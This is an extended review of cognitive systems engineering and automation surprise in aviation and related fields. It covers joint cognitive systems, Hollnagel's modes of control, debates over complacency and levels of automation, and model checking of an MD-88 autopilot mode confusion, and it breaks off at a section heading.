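Hollnagel and Woods named the new field in their 1983 paper *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted in 1999). They contrasted it with traditional research on people and machines, which had dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters. Baxter, in a 2011 handbook entry also called *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, lists three problems that prompted the field: computers were making workplaces more complex, poor use of new technology was contributing to failures such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and existing models treated people as fairly simple processors of information.

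Woods soon applied the idea to computer programs that give expert advice. His *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) describes a hypothetical "computer consultant" that might, for example, diagnose a patient. The user starts a session, the program asks for data, and the user types it in. The program then offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Its designers have concentrated on making the solutions usually correct and have left the user to gather data for the program and catch its mistakes.

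The user is responsible for the outcome but has little real control over how the program reaches its solution. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the program are too serious, a doctor may accept whatever it recommends. Or he may look for reasons to distrust it and reject everything. Woods calls this a responsibility-authority double bind. It seldom arises when a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, because the specialist generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

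A program that is usually right can also do worse with a user than without one. Suppose it gets 90 cases out of 100 right. The user corrects five of its ten errors but replaces nine of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 86 cases right, four fewer than the program alone. The user helps only if he corrects more errors than he introduces, and the program's own accuracy does not show whether he will. Woods therefore wanted designers to judge how the person and the program perform together.

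Woods also looked at studies of computer users who went to human advisers for help. The unsatisfactory advisers controlled the conversation. They asked for particular facts and gave a solution with little explanation, and they often solved a slightly different problem from the one the user had. In the more successful meetings, the user and the adviser shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods suggested that a program could likewise give feedback on the user's own plan, such as a warning about a side effect.

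### What counts as a cognitive system?

In a passage from the 1983 paper reprinted in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system partly as one that pursues goals by manipulating symbols and uses knowledge of itself and the world to plan and change its actions.

They later developed their account in two books, one on theory in 2005 and one on practical cases in 2006. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, reviews both and quotes a new definition from the 2005 book, in which a cognitive system is one that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, so an anti-entropic end is to keep something in order when it would otherwise become disordered. For example, the crew and autopilot keep returning an aircraft to its path as wind pushes it off.

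The 2005 definition no longer mentions symbols or knowledge. An analyst who uses it has to decide only whether the crew and the aircraft together stay in control as conditions change, not whether an autopilot thinks. The definition is very broad, and Baxter notes that it covers most living organisms, some machines, and organisations.

A person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, and so is a group of two or more people. A person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one. Someone with a hammer would count as a joint system, but Baxter explains that researchers concentrate on harder cases. These have at least one of three features, all of which are present in an airliner: it takes more than a simple action to get a response, the equipment is partly unpredictable, or the user does not set the pace of events.

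Hollnagel and Woods also distinguish two ways a tool can mediate between a person and the work. It can amplify what the person does, as power steering adds force to a driver's turn of the wheel, or it can interpret the work for the person, who then knows only what the tool displays. They warn that someone who relies on a machine as an interpreter may gain only a shallow understanding of the process behind the display, and they want designers to build tools that amplify what people do.

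In a modern cockpit, a pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft respond to the controls, but a pilot using vertical navigation mode has to read the computer's descent plan on a screen.

### Where does the system end?

Baxter explains that the boundary of a joint system depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to find out. To study how a pilot keeps the wings level in turbulence, an analyst may need to include only that pilot and the flight controls. A study of how a flight descends from 33,000 feet to the runway has to include both pilots, the autopilot and the flight management system. An analyst who asks why crews continue unstable approaches, as the Asiana crew did at San Francisco, must also include the airline, which trains its crews and writes their rules.

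Harris, discussing air transport, explains that Hollnagel compared these possible boundaries to the layers of an onion. The analyst chooses a boundary to suit the question, and none of them is the final edge of the system.

An analyst who draws the boundary of a joint cognitive system too narrowly can leave out people who matter. AeroSafety World's *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2010) describes accidents in which pilots had discouraged cabin crew from reporting technical irregularities, or flight attendants had hesitated to report possible threats. Looking only at the cockpit, the analyst would find that the pilots lacked information but might not find out why.

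New technology can also move the system's boundary. In *Flight decks and free flight* (2007), Hollnagel gave the example of a proposal to let crews choose more of their own route instead of having controllers manage it. Most human factors research had focused on how this would affect pilots in the cockpit. Hollnagel expected it to change how people in the air and on the ground divided the work, and he wanted researchers to understand those changes before they studied pilots' performance.

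Analysts choose where to draw the boundary of a joint cognitive system, so two analysts can draw it differently for the same accident and reach different explanations. Each should at least state which question they based their choice on.

### Four modes of control

Hollnagel's contextual control model, published in 1993, describes how much control a joint system has over events. Its core is a loop in which people act on their understanding of the situation, their actions and outside events change the situation, and feedback about the change alters their understanding.

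The model has four modes of control, which are ways of working rather than autopilot modes. The first three columns of the table follow a summary in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives invented examples.

| Mode of control | Time people feel they have | How they choose what to do next | A crew that is too high on an approach |
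|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Too little | More or less at random | Tries one button after another |
| Opportunistic | Only just enough | From habit, or from whatever stands out | Selects a familiar descent mode without checking what it will do now |
| Tactical | Enough | From a plan or past experience | Follows the usual steps for a steeper descent |
| Strategic | Plenty | By predicting the results | Asks for a longer route after checking the fuel and weather |

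People in scrambled control pursue a single goal and barely check the results of their actions, while people in strategic control can consider several goals and evaluate the results thoroughly. The Asiana pilot seems to have been in opportunistic control when he selected flight level change without allowing for the altitude he had set.

The main factor that moves a system between modes is how much time people feel they have. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* how a loss or gain of control can build on itself. If someone who already feels short of time takes a wrong action, they are further from the goal with less time left, and may panic. A correct action brings the goal closer, so more time seems available and control improves. People's sense of how much time they have depends on the actual time, the pace of events, their competence,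 their organisation's support, and the equipment.

An automation surprise uses up time. A crew that does not know what the autopilot is doing must find out while the aircraft keeps flying, and so can slip from tactical to opportunistic control even if nothing has broken. Poor feedback makes this worse because the crew takes longer to diagnose the problem. Pilots who switch to simpler modes when the flight management system becomes confusing may be giving themselves more time. They lose some of the computer's help, but they can predict what the aircraft will do.

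Hollnagel expected people to move through the modes mostly in order. Stanton and colleagues tested this with 24 teams of four, who ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. One researcher watched the videos and assigned a mode to each minute. All but five of the 280 mode changes were to a neighbouring mode. But almost anything that rises and falls gradually would show this pattern if observers divided it into four levels. The result is therefore better evidence for the order of the modes than for Hollnagel's explanation of why people move between them.

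The teams' working conditions also affected their control. Some teams sat together, and others worked in separate rooms linked by telephone and video. Half of each group used a realistic picture of the network, and half used an abstract diagram. Teams that sat together spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the diagram, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the realistic picture. So changing how people work together can change how well they control a process, even if the task stays the same.

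Woltjer and colleagues applied the model to airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator. A change in the wind forced the crews to abandon their landing, the autopilot failed to follow the selected heading, and birds damaged three of the four engines. The researchers classified how nine crews managed the engines and flew the second approach. Separately, aviation industry experts recorded how many desirable actions each crew took.

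One crew turned back towards the runway early, which left it too little time to deal with the engines. The researchers judged it to be close to scrambled control, and it took 14% of the desirable actions for the engines and 13% for the approach. A second crew made time to run through its procedures. It was mostly in strategic control, and took 57% of the engine actions and 75% of the approach actions. A third crew managed its engines opportunistically but made time on the approach and reached strategic control there. It took 29% of the engine actions and 75% of the approach actions, so a crew can control one task much better than another on the same flight.

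In general, crews in higher modes of control took more of the desirable actions. But the two measures overlap, because the researchers considered how thoroughly a crew evaluated its situation when judging its mode of control, and the experts counted reviewing the aircraft's condition as a desirable action. The comparison also does not show that extra time caused the better performance, since more skilled crews might have felt less rushed because they knew what to do.

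### Lists of what people and machines do best

Designers have often tried to divide work between people and machines by asking which is better at each part. *The ironies of human factors* traces this method to Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors engineering, who asked in 1951 which functions should go to people and which to machines. The resulting lists credit people with strengths like judgement and improvisation, and machines with speed and steady repetition. They are called Fitts lists or, less kindly, MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

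Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such lists cannot improve coordination between people and automation. Automation changes the work itself, and people must adapt their skills and routines. Designers who simply divide up the tasks are relying on the substitution myth, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask about people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

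Substitution works when the parts of a system do not affect one another, as *The ironies of human factors* points out. Replacing a light bulb, for example, does not affect the other bulbs in a building. In a hospital, changing one task can affect other people's work. When bar codes were used to check packets against orders, some orders became slower for pharmacists to process, and some doctors stopped routinely reviewing their patients' medicines. A list comparing how well people and computers check packets would make the task look ideal for a computer with a scanner, but it would not include these other changes.

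Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended Fitts's list in a 2014 article on why it has persisted. They argued that the list does well by the usual standards for a scientific theory, such as plausibility, simplicity and generality. They also thought it captured the most important regularity in automation, that a machine should take over only the functions it performs better than a person.

This is a fair defence of the list as a first step. Nobody wants a pilot to hold an altitude by hand for ten hours, and a designer needs some reason to automate one function and not another. Critics of the list also have to compare what people and machines can do, if only to decide what each needs from the other. But the list considers functions one at a time, so a design can allocate every function sensibly and still fail where the functions interact.

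### Three descriptions of a missed descent

The missed descent on the Boeing 737-300 is a failure of this kind. The computer is good at calculating when to start descending, and the autopilot at following the calculated path, but the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude if neither pilot has set a lower altitude on the panel.

An investigator could call this pilot error, because both pilots forgot a required step. He would look at factors such as their training, how tired they were, and whether they followed the checklist, and might recommend a reminder or more training. This description is accurate, and may be enough for a crew that understood the system and had a single lapse, but it is less satisfactory when many pilots make similar mistakes, as they did in Sarter and Woods's simulator.

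Another investigator might blame the designers for automating too much. She would record which tasks the machine performed and how often pilots still did them by hand, and she might recommend that airlines restrict the use of vertical navigation mode. That would prevent this surprise, but crews would have to manage more of the descent themselves. The diagnosis is also doubtful, since the aircraft failed to descend only because a person still had to permit it. Automating that step too would have started the descent on time, but the crew would have lost a safeguard against descending without permission.

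An investigator using the joint-system account would look for where coordination between the crew and the automation failed. Hollnagel's extended control model can help by separating four kinds of control that happen at the same time: setting goals, planning how to reach them, carrying out the plan, and directly controlling the aircraft. On this flight, the crew chose the destination and programmed the route, the computer calculated the descent, and the autopilot held the aircraft's height. The autopilot could follow the computer's plan only if a pilot turned a knob. Woltjer and colleagues' study found a similar gap between planning and action in the weaker crews, who often made decisions that did not lead to action.

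This description calls for additional facts:

- what each pilot thought the altitude on the panel did, and whether they had ever seen it override a programmed descent;
- which targets were visible, and which were on a page that nobody had open;
- what the controller had asked for, and what else the crew was doing in the minutes before the top of descent;
- how other crews remember to reset the altitude on flights where nothing goes wrong.

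The last of these is easy to overlook because people don't file reports about descents that begin on time. For example, if most crews reset the altitude as soon as a controller clears them to descend, a late clearance could remove the cue they rely on. An investigator who asked only why this crew forgot might not find out about that cue.

The facts also suggest more remedies. Designers could warn pilots before the top of descent that the panel altitude will block the descent, and could display the two targets side by side. Instructors could let pilots experience the override in a simulator. An airline could specify which pilot resets the altitude, and when. A reminder might still help, but the investigator would now know what to remind the crew of and when.

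The extra detail takes work to collect, and much of it is missing from a normal incident report. The joint-system description still includes the pilots' omission, but it also explains how that omission could stop a descent that both pilots believed they had already arranged.

### People reshape tools, and tools reshape work

Hollnagel and Woods expect people to change their behaviour whenever a new machine changes the demands of their work. A new tool makes some strategies easier and others harder, so people adopt different ones. They also alter the tool, or how they set it up, to suit the strategies they prefer. The altered tool then changes the work again. On this account, such adaptation is normal and can be explained without assuming that people are lazy or resist technology.

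The anaesthetists with the new heart-surgery monitor did both. *The ironies of human factors* quotes Cook and Woods's description of how staff prepared the monitor. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, set the sensors to zero, chose which readings would appear together, and opened the window that showed them. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although it appeared only because someone had done all this. The flexible display had added a new job to the preparations for surgery.

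Designers can easily miss such work. *The ironies of human factors* distinguishes "work-as-imagined", how designers and managers assume people do a job, from "work-as-done", how people actually do it. The two always differ to some extent because nobody can foresee every condition in which people will use a device. People adapt to unforeseen conditions by varying what they do. If managers try to remove all this variation through stricter rules, they may make the equipment unusable.

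A design can restrict people's strategies, for example by giving them a short menu. In a passage that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods argue that such a menu makes a system easier to use in the situations its designer anticipated, but that in other situations people may be unable to explore how it works or find another way to do the job. They must then behave like a simple machine, giving only the inputs that the computer can accept. The 737-300 pilots who got the message "Invalid Entry" were in this position.

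Adapting to a new tool is normal, but it can still be dangerous. The Tesla drivers who learned how little their car required of them were adapting, just as the anaesthetists were.

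## Does the joint-system explanation fit the evidence better than one about individual minds?

One explanation for the Tesla drivers' behavior is that they became complacent, which places the cause in their minds. Another is that the drivers and the car settled into a routine, in which nudging the wheel stopped the warning and let the driver look away again. A manufacturer that accepts the first explanation will try to make drivers more vigilant, while one that accepts the second will have to change what the car requires of them. Human factors researchers have argued for more than twenty years about which kind of explanation is better.

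### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that their field is prone to folk models, everyday ideas about the mind that people treat as scientific explanations. Complacency was their main example. They objected that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

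Suppose a crew misses a mode change, and an investigator concludes that they were complacent. If the missed change is the only evidence of complacency, calling them complacent just renames the event. The conclusion is also hard to disprove, because even if eye tracking later showed that both pilots had looked at the annunciation, the investigator could say that they had looked at it complacently.

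Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. An investigator could record, for example, how long the crew took to respond and what else they were doing at the time.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending three ideas that had come under the same attack: trust in automation, mental workload (how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up) and situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is happening around them). They argued that many experiments support all three, and that researchers can measure them separately from performance.

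Laboratory experiments can answer the charge of circularity because they measure loss of awareness separately from the mistakes it is supposed to explain. A researcher can freeze a simulation, ask pilots which mode is active, restart it, and see whether those who answered wrongly handle the next mode change worse. If they do no worse, the explanation has failed a test. An accident investigator usually has no such measurement and has to infer the loss of awareness from the mistake itself, so in an accident report the term can be only a label for that mistake.

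Researchers can also measure complacency once they have set the standard that Moray asked for. If an operator should look at a gauge every 30 seconds but looks every 90, the shortfall is the measure of complacency. It doesn't explain why the operator looks too rarely, but Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model, the loop of learned carelessness, offers an explanation.

### Surprise as a failed interpretation

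*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) describes surprise without relying on complacency. Its model, the crew-aircraft contextual control loop, extends the control loop at the centre of Hollnagel's model by adding sensemaking, the continuous effort to fit what one observes to what one expects.

Rankin and colleagues call a pilot's current interpretation of the situation a frame. The frame guides where the pilot looks and what he does, and what happens next either fits the frame or changes it. A surprise occurs when the pilot notices something that does not fit. The model treats this cycle as a loop and has one for each pilot. Conversation links the two pilots' loops, and the controls and displays link both to the aircraft.

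Pilots who notice a mismatch may dismiss it and keep their frame, extend the frame to cover it, or compare several possible explanations. If they don't have time for this, they may have to switch to a new frame within seconds, or stop looking for an explanation and do something they know will work.

The model comes from interviews with 20 airline pilots, who described 48 surprises. On one flight, the crew forgot to engage the second autopilot during an approach. When they abandoned the landing, the first autopilot disconnected, as it does on that aircraft when only one is engaged. The nose still rose because the autopilot had earlier trimmed the aircraft nose-up. The crew expected the nose to rise, so they went on believing that the autopilot was flying.

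On another flight, a warning showed that the fuel was unbalanced while the captain was out of the cockpit. The first officer found a difference of 600 kilograms between the wing tanks, decided that there was a leak and took out the fuel leak checklist. When the captain came back, the first officer presented the problem as a leak. Both men then looked for evidence of a leak and followed the checklist until they had shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged valve in the system that moves fuel between the tanks. Neither pilot noticed that although one tank was low, the other still held as much fuel as before take-off.

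Complacency might explain the first case, since the crew did not check whether the autopilot was on. It explains the second poorly, because those pilots were working hard on the problem. Their interpretation determined where they looked, and the captain got his interpretation from the first officer. Cases like this favour a model of two linked pilots over a model of one.

Rankin and colleagues contrast their approach with research on situation awareness, which they say describes what a person knows at one point in time. The crew did lose awareness of the fuel, but that does not explain why the pilots never compared the tanks with their contents before take-off.

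The interviews suggest how surprise might work but do not test the model. The researchers analysed the pilots' stories in terms of frames from the start, so they were bound to find frames. The pilots were also unusually experienced, averaging 10,892 flying hours, and 14 of the 20 were instructors or examiners. Rankin and colleagues treat the stories as approximate and say their general findings still need validation. A frame is an inferred state of mind, so Dekker and Hollnagel's first objection applies to it too. If an investigator infers that a crew had the wrong frame only from what they did wrong, this explains little more than calling them complacent.

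### Two hundred pilots and two models

*Models of Automation Surprise* attempts to test the contextual control loop against Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model. De Boer and Dekker used answers from the Dutch survey, which was designed mainly to measure how often surprises occur. They derived three predictions from each model and compared them with what pilots said about their latest surprise.

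| Question | Integrated model | Contextual control loop | Pilots' answers, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot's trust in the automation fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% of 180 reported no change; 9% chose the upper half of the scale |
| Who or what revealed the surprise? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot, 89% of 176; an alert, 7%; a colleague, 5% |
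| What caused it? | Too much trust, or lack of situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | System malfunction, 63%; wrong input, 24%; lack of knowledge, 19%; too much trust, 12%; lack of awareness, 8% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers fit the contextual control loop on all three points. None of the three holds up well.

The contextual control loop's prediction that trust will "not necessarily" fall is compatible with any result. It fits the finding that 41% of the pilots lost at least some trust, but it would have fitted just as well if 90% had. The integrated model's prediction that one contradiction may reduce trust considerably is not much firmer. A surprise also need not give a pilot any reason to distrust the machine. The pilot whose aircraft turned back because the crew had just programmed a new approach knew at once that it was following their instructions.

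The statistical tests do not help decide between the two explanations, because they show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither explanation predicts an even spread.

The second result is largely due to the wording of the question, which asked pilots about surprises that had made them exclaim. This left out surprises they never noticed, which are the kind complacency should produce. Alarms would not have been evidence against the contextual control loop either. Rankin and colleagues report that most of the nine cases they present in detail involved clear warnings or obvious physical changes.

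Pilots chose "system malfunction" in nearly two-thirds of cases, so the evidence about causes depends on how we interpret that answer. De Boer and Dekker count it as lack of understanding. They argue that certified aircraft systems rarely fail, so the pilots had probably misunderstood equipment that was working. That is surely true of some pilots, but surprises are rare too, at about one in 110 flights. If every reported malfunction were real, a pilot would meet one about once in 175 flights, which is not obviously too often for minor faults. The questionnaire also listed lack of knowledge separately, and pilots could have chosen both.

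The published percentages also have different denominators. Pilots gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. They cited too much trust 38 times, which is 12% of the reasons but 21% of the surprises, and lack of situation awareness 25 times, or 8% and 14%. The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of the surprises, because 63% of the 315 reasons would be 198, which is more than the 180 surprises.

The figures for wrong input and lack of knowledge are almost certainly shares of the surprises too. According to the caption to the chart of causes, the total exceeds 100%, which would be impossible if the percentages were shares of the reasons. If they are shares of the surprises, about 34 pilots blamed lack of knowledge and 38 blamed too much trust. Too much trust, which the integrated model predicts, was then slightly more common than lack of knowledge, which the contextual control loop predicts,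 unless one adds the malfunctions to the loop's total.

Pilots also rated how often each cause contributes to surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and lack of awareness 2.6. These ratings slightly support De Boer and Dekker's conclusion, but they depend on pilots recognising their own complacency, which is difficult if they did not realise that a check was due.

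Even a clear result from the survey would not have shown whether the joint-system explanation fits better than one about individual minds. The survey compared two explanations, lack of knowledge and excessive trust, and both are about an individual pilot's mind. The three questions did not cover how the displays, the other pilot or the airline had contributed.

### More automation, worse failures

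The best-known result from research on individual minds comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. It combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of a task or performs later stages of it. A system that highlights a fault has a low degree of automation, and one that diagnoses and corrects the fault has a high degree.

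With more automation, people performed better while the machine worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. Their situation awareness also tended to fall. The harm was most likely when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

The result supports Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves operators badly prepared for when they are needed. It also gives designers a more definite prediction than the contextual control loop does. If they replace a system that recommends actions with one that carries them out, they can expect a gain in ordinary operation and a loss when the system breaks down.

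Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have run studies in realistic control-room simulators for many years, doubt that the prediction applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. They compare those four with their own new experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked with four levels of automated procedures in a full simulator.

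| Participants | Performance while the automation worked | Performance after returning to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, on a task outside their expertise | Worse with more automation | No result given | No relation |
| Military personnel, in futuristic scenarios | No relation | No result given | No relation |
| Air traffic controllers | No relation | No relation | No relation |
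| Airline pilots | Better with more automation | No result given | No result given |
| Nuclear operators | No relation | No result given | Better with more automation |

There is little sign of the trade-off here, and the nuclear operators' awareness changed in the opposite direction to what Onnasch and colleagues found. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but find little evidence for it in complex work.

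The table is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. Only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for performance after returning to manual control, so the other four, including the nuclear experiment, cannot show whether people did worse when the automation failed. "No relation" can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, because Jamieson and Skraaning followed Onnasch and colleagues' method and ranked two conditions differently only if the difference was statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about this method themselves, and any flaw in it would also affect the original meta-analysis.

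Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning had published the nuclear experiment in full. They accepted that the amount of automation had not affected the operators' performance but denied that the experiment properly tested the lumberjack effect. Among other things, they objected to how it measured situation awareness and suggested that it might have been too small to detect an effect.

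The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for laboratory tasks but largely untested for experts doing their own jobs. When automation fails, experts' performance might suffer less because they have years of practice to fall back on, or more because they have had years to get used to automation that works. The eighteen experiments were done mostly with students, so they cannot show which is true.

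The limits of the evidence are easy to overlook when a finding is applied in a new field. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed human factors research for people who automate office work. They repeat the finding that higher levels of automation reduce workload but risk lower awareness and more missed failures, although they ask how far lessons from plane crashes and nuclear accidents apply to offices.

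Jamieson and Skraaning also object to the idea that automation comes in levels at all. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on several airlines that had taught pilots a fixed hierarchy of levels. After using the hierarchy in service, the airlines decided that it didn't exist, because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle, flight directors and flight management system in many ways. For example, it is hard to say whether an aircraft with the autopilot on and the autothrottle off is more automated than one with the opposite settings.

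David Kaber admitted that individual experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results. He still wanted to refine the models, because designers find them convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer. In their reply to his paper, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that a model that predicts poorly is not useful just because it has no replacement, and that the field has had 65 years to improve these models.

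### What would count against each account?

The integrated model predicts what will happen if only the machine's reliability or the person's other tasks change. For example, someone whose machine has long worked steadily should check it less than someone whose machine has been erratic, even if their displays and training are identical. The 1993 experiment on complacency could have contradicted this prediction, but its results roughly matched it. The joint-system account is compatible with the result, but the result does not follow from the idea that people and machines form one unit.

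The joint-system account predicts that changing the links between people and the machine, such as what the displays show or how a team shares its work, will change how often surprises happen, even if the people and the machine's reliability stay the same. It also predicts that different crews will run into trouble at the same points, where one part of the system depends on another in ways that are hard to see.

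Some evidence favors the joint-system explanation. Many pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator made the same mistakes, and in Mauro and colleagues' study, pilots' success at explaining a surprise depended on the incident but not detectably on their experience. Someone who studies individual minds can reply that some systems are harder to understand than others. Stanton and colleagues' results are harder to explain that way, because the teams' control of the gas network depended partly on whether their members sat together.

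In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) uses an accident to support the joint-system explanation. Culture, faulty mental models and old systems that were still in use all contributed, and no training, written guidance or likely experience would have prepared the people involved. Telling operators to be more vigilant would not have helped much, since they had no way of knowing what to look for. But this is one accident, chosen to illustrate the account, and the faulty mental models are again part of individual minds.

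Researchers could use the missed descent on the Boeing 737-300 to compare the two explanations directly. They could give one group of crews a display that shows the panel altitude next to the programmed one. A second group could keep the old display but fly an autopilot that sometimes fails, which should make them check it more often. If inattention is the main cause, the second group should miss fewer descents than crews with the ordinary autopilot. If the main cause is that the two altitudes are hard to compare, the first group should improve more. Both groups might improve, and the size of each improvement would then show how much each cause contributes.

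No experiment like this could refute the joint-system account as a whole. After any automation surprise, an analyst can describe it as a breakdown in coordination and redraw the boundary of the system to include whatever seems to have caused it. The account also fits whether people adapt to a new device well or badly. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that no evidence can prove a folk model wrong therefore applies to the joint-system account they support. It also applies to the general idea that minds process information, which is compatible with almost any pattern of attention.

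More specific claims can be shown to be wrong. *The ironies of human factors*, a recent statement of Hollnagel and Dekker's position, claims that trying to restrict people's performance through training or design makes it more variable. Researchers could test this by tightening the procedures on some hospital wards and not on others. If work on the stricter wards became more uniform, the claim would be wrong, at least for those wards. The paper also claims that no system could function without variation in how people work, which is too general to test because every working system seems to confirm it.

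Some specific claims have had mixed results. Sarter and Woods's three conditions for a surprise leave out many of the triggers in Trippe and Mauro's incident reports. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, tested whether training could improve sensemaking and whether better sensemaking went with better performance. The training led pilots to do more to prepare for things that might go wrong. Several behaviours that the researchers expected to matter, such as gaining time before starting to solve a problem, correlated with better performance, but the correlations were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many.

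## How much can be predicted before a system goes into service?

Most of the surprises and workarounds described so far were discovered after a system was in use. To find them earlier, designers have to forecast whether the machine will ever behave in a way that confuses its users, and how those users will change the way they work. The machine's behaviour is easier to forecast because it follows written rules.

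### A climb through 5,000 feet

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, by Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), uses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen altitude. He also selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute.

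At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that holds airspeed instead of climb rate. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically changed to capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

He presumably thought he was choosing a faster climb to 5,000 feet. But the autopilot had disarmed the capture function on entering capture mode, and turning the wheel then took it out of capture mode, so nothing limited the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The capture function had armed and then disarmed. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

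The only sign of the danger was that one window among the mode annunciations had gone blank. Nobody can read a display and stop their hand in a tenth of a second, so closer monitoring would not have prevented the captain's action, though it might have let him correct the mistake before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

### Comparing the pilot's model with the autopilot

A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in, with a rule for which state follows each event. A light switch has two states, on and off, and pressing it changes one to the other. Rushby and his co-authors described both the autopilot and a plausible mental model as state machines. The tables below are simplified versions of both that leave out some buttons. Each cell gives the state that follows the event at the top of the column.

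| Pilot's mental model | Pilot changes climb mode or rate | Aircraft nears target | Aircraft reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb has a limit | Climb has a limit | Climb has a limit | Holding altitude |
| Climb has no limit | Climb has no limit | Climb has no limit | Climb has no limit |

| Autopilot | Pilot changes climb mode or rate | Aircraft nears target | Aircraft reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|
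| Armed | Armed | Capturing | Holding altitude |
| Capturing | No limit | Capturing | Holding altitude |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The pilot's model has no "capturing" state. That need not cause trouble, because a useful mental model leaves out details that the pilot can safely ignore. To find out whether this detail is safe to ignore, an analyst needs a rule for when the two machines agree. Here they agree if

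the pilot believes the climb has a limit exactly when the autopilot is armed or capturing.

The analyst then gives both machines the same events and looks for the first disagreement.

| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets 5,000 feet | Climb has a limit | Armed | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Climb has a limit | Capturing | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climb has a limit | No limit | No |

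Anyone can find the problem by eye in tables this small, but a real autopilot needs much larger ones. A model checker is a program that does the search. It tries every possible event from the starting state, notes each new combination of states, and tries every event from there. It stops when no new combinations are left or when the machines disagree, in which case it prints the sequence of events that led to the disagreement.

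In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) used a model checker called Murφ, which found the MD-88 sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer.

The description was small because Rushby left out heights and speeds and recorded only whether the aircraft was near or at its target. He also allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching the target before getting near it. This errs on the safe side, because if the checker finds no mismatch between the machines even when impossible events can happen, there will be none in a more realistic version either. The analyst has to add detail only if the checker reports a mismatch that could not occur in flight.

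### Repairs that created new surprises

Leveson and Palmer analysed this case before Rushby did, in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* (1997). They described the software's behaviour formally and searched the description by hand for features that tend to cause mistakes. One such feature is an indirect mode change, and their search identified the change to capture mode as one. To fix the problem, they suggested keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude.

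When Rushby put this repair into his model, the checker found a new disagreement. A pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button on the way up would disarm the capture function while believing it was still armed. Rushby changed the model so that the button only suspended capture. The checker then found that if a pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the limit, an aircraft already in capture mode would still level off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button in that mode, and the checker reported no more errors.

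That result assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing in capture mode, because Rushby's code ignores the button press in the pilot's mental model as well as in the autopilot. The original mental model did not include capture mode. A pilot who expected the button to work would still be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, and the checker found many errors. He then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action. The pilot could then always predict the result of his actions. But this modelled pilot always looks at the light and understands it, unlike the 747-400 pilots who missed or misunderstood automatic mode changes.

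The later surprises are the best evidence for the method, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported the one their own repair caused when they inspected by hand, although they had warned that the repair might interfere with other things the autopilot should do. The evidence is still limited, because researchers already knew about the original MD-88 surprise and Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot.

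### A display that leaves out what the pilot needs

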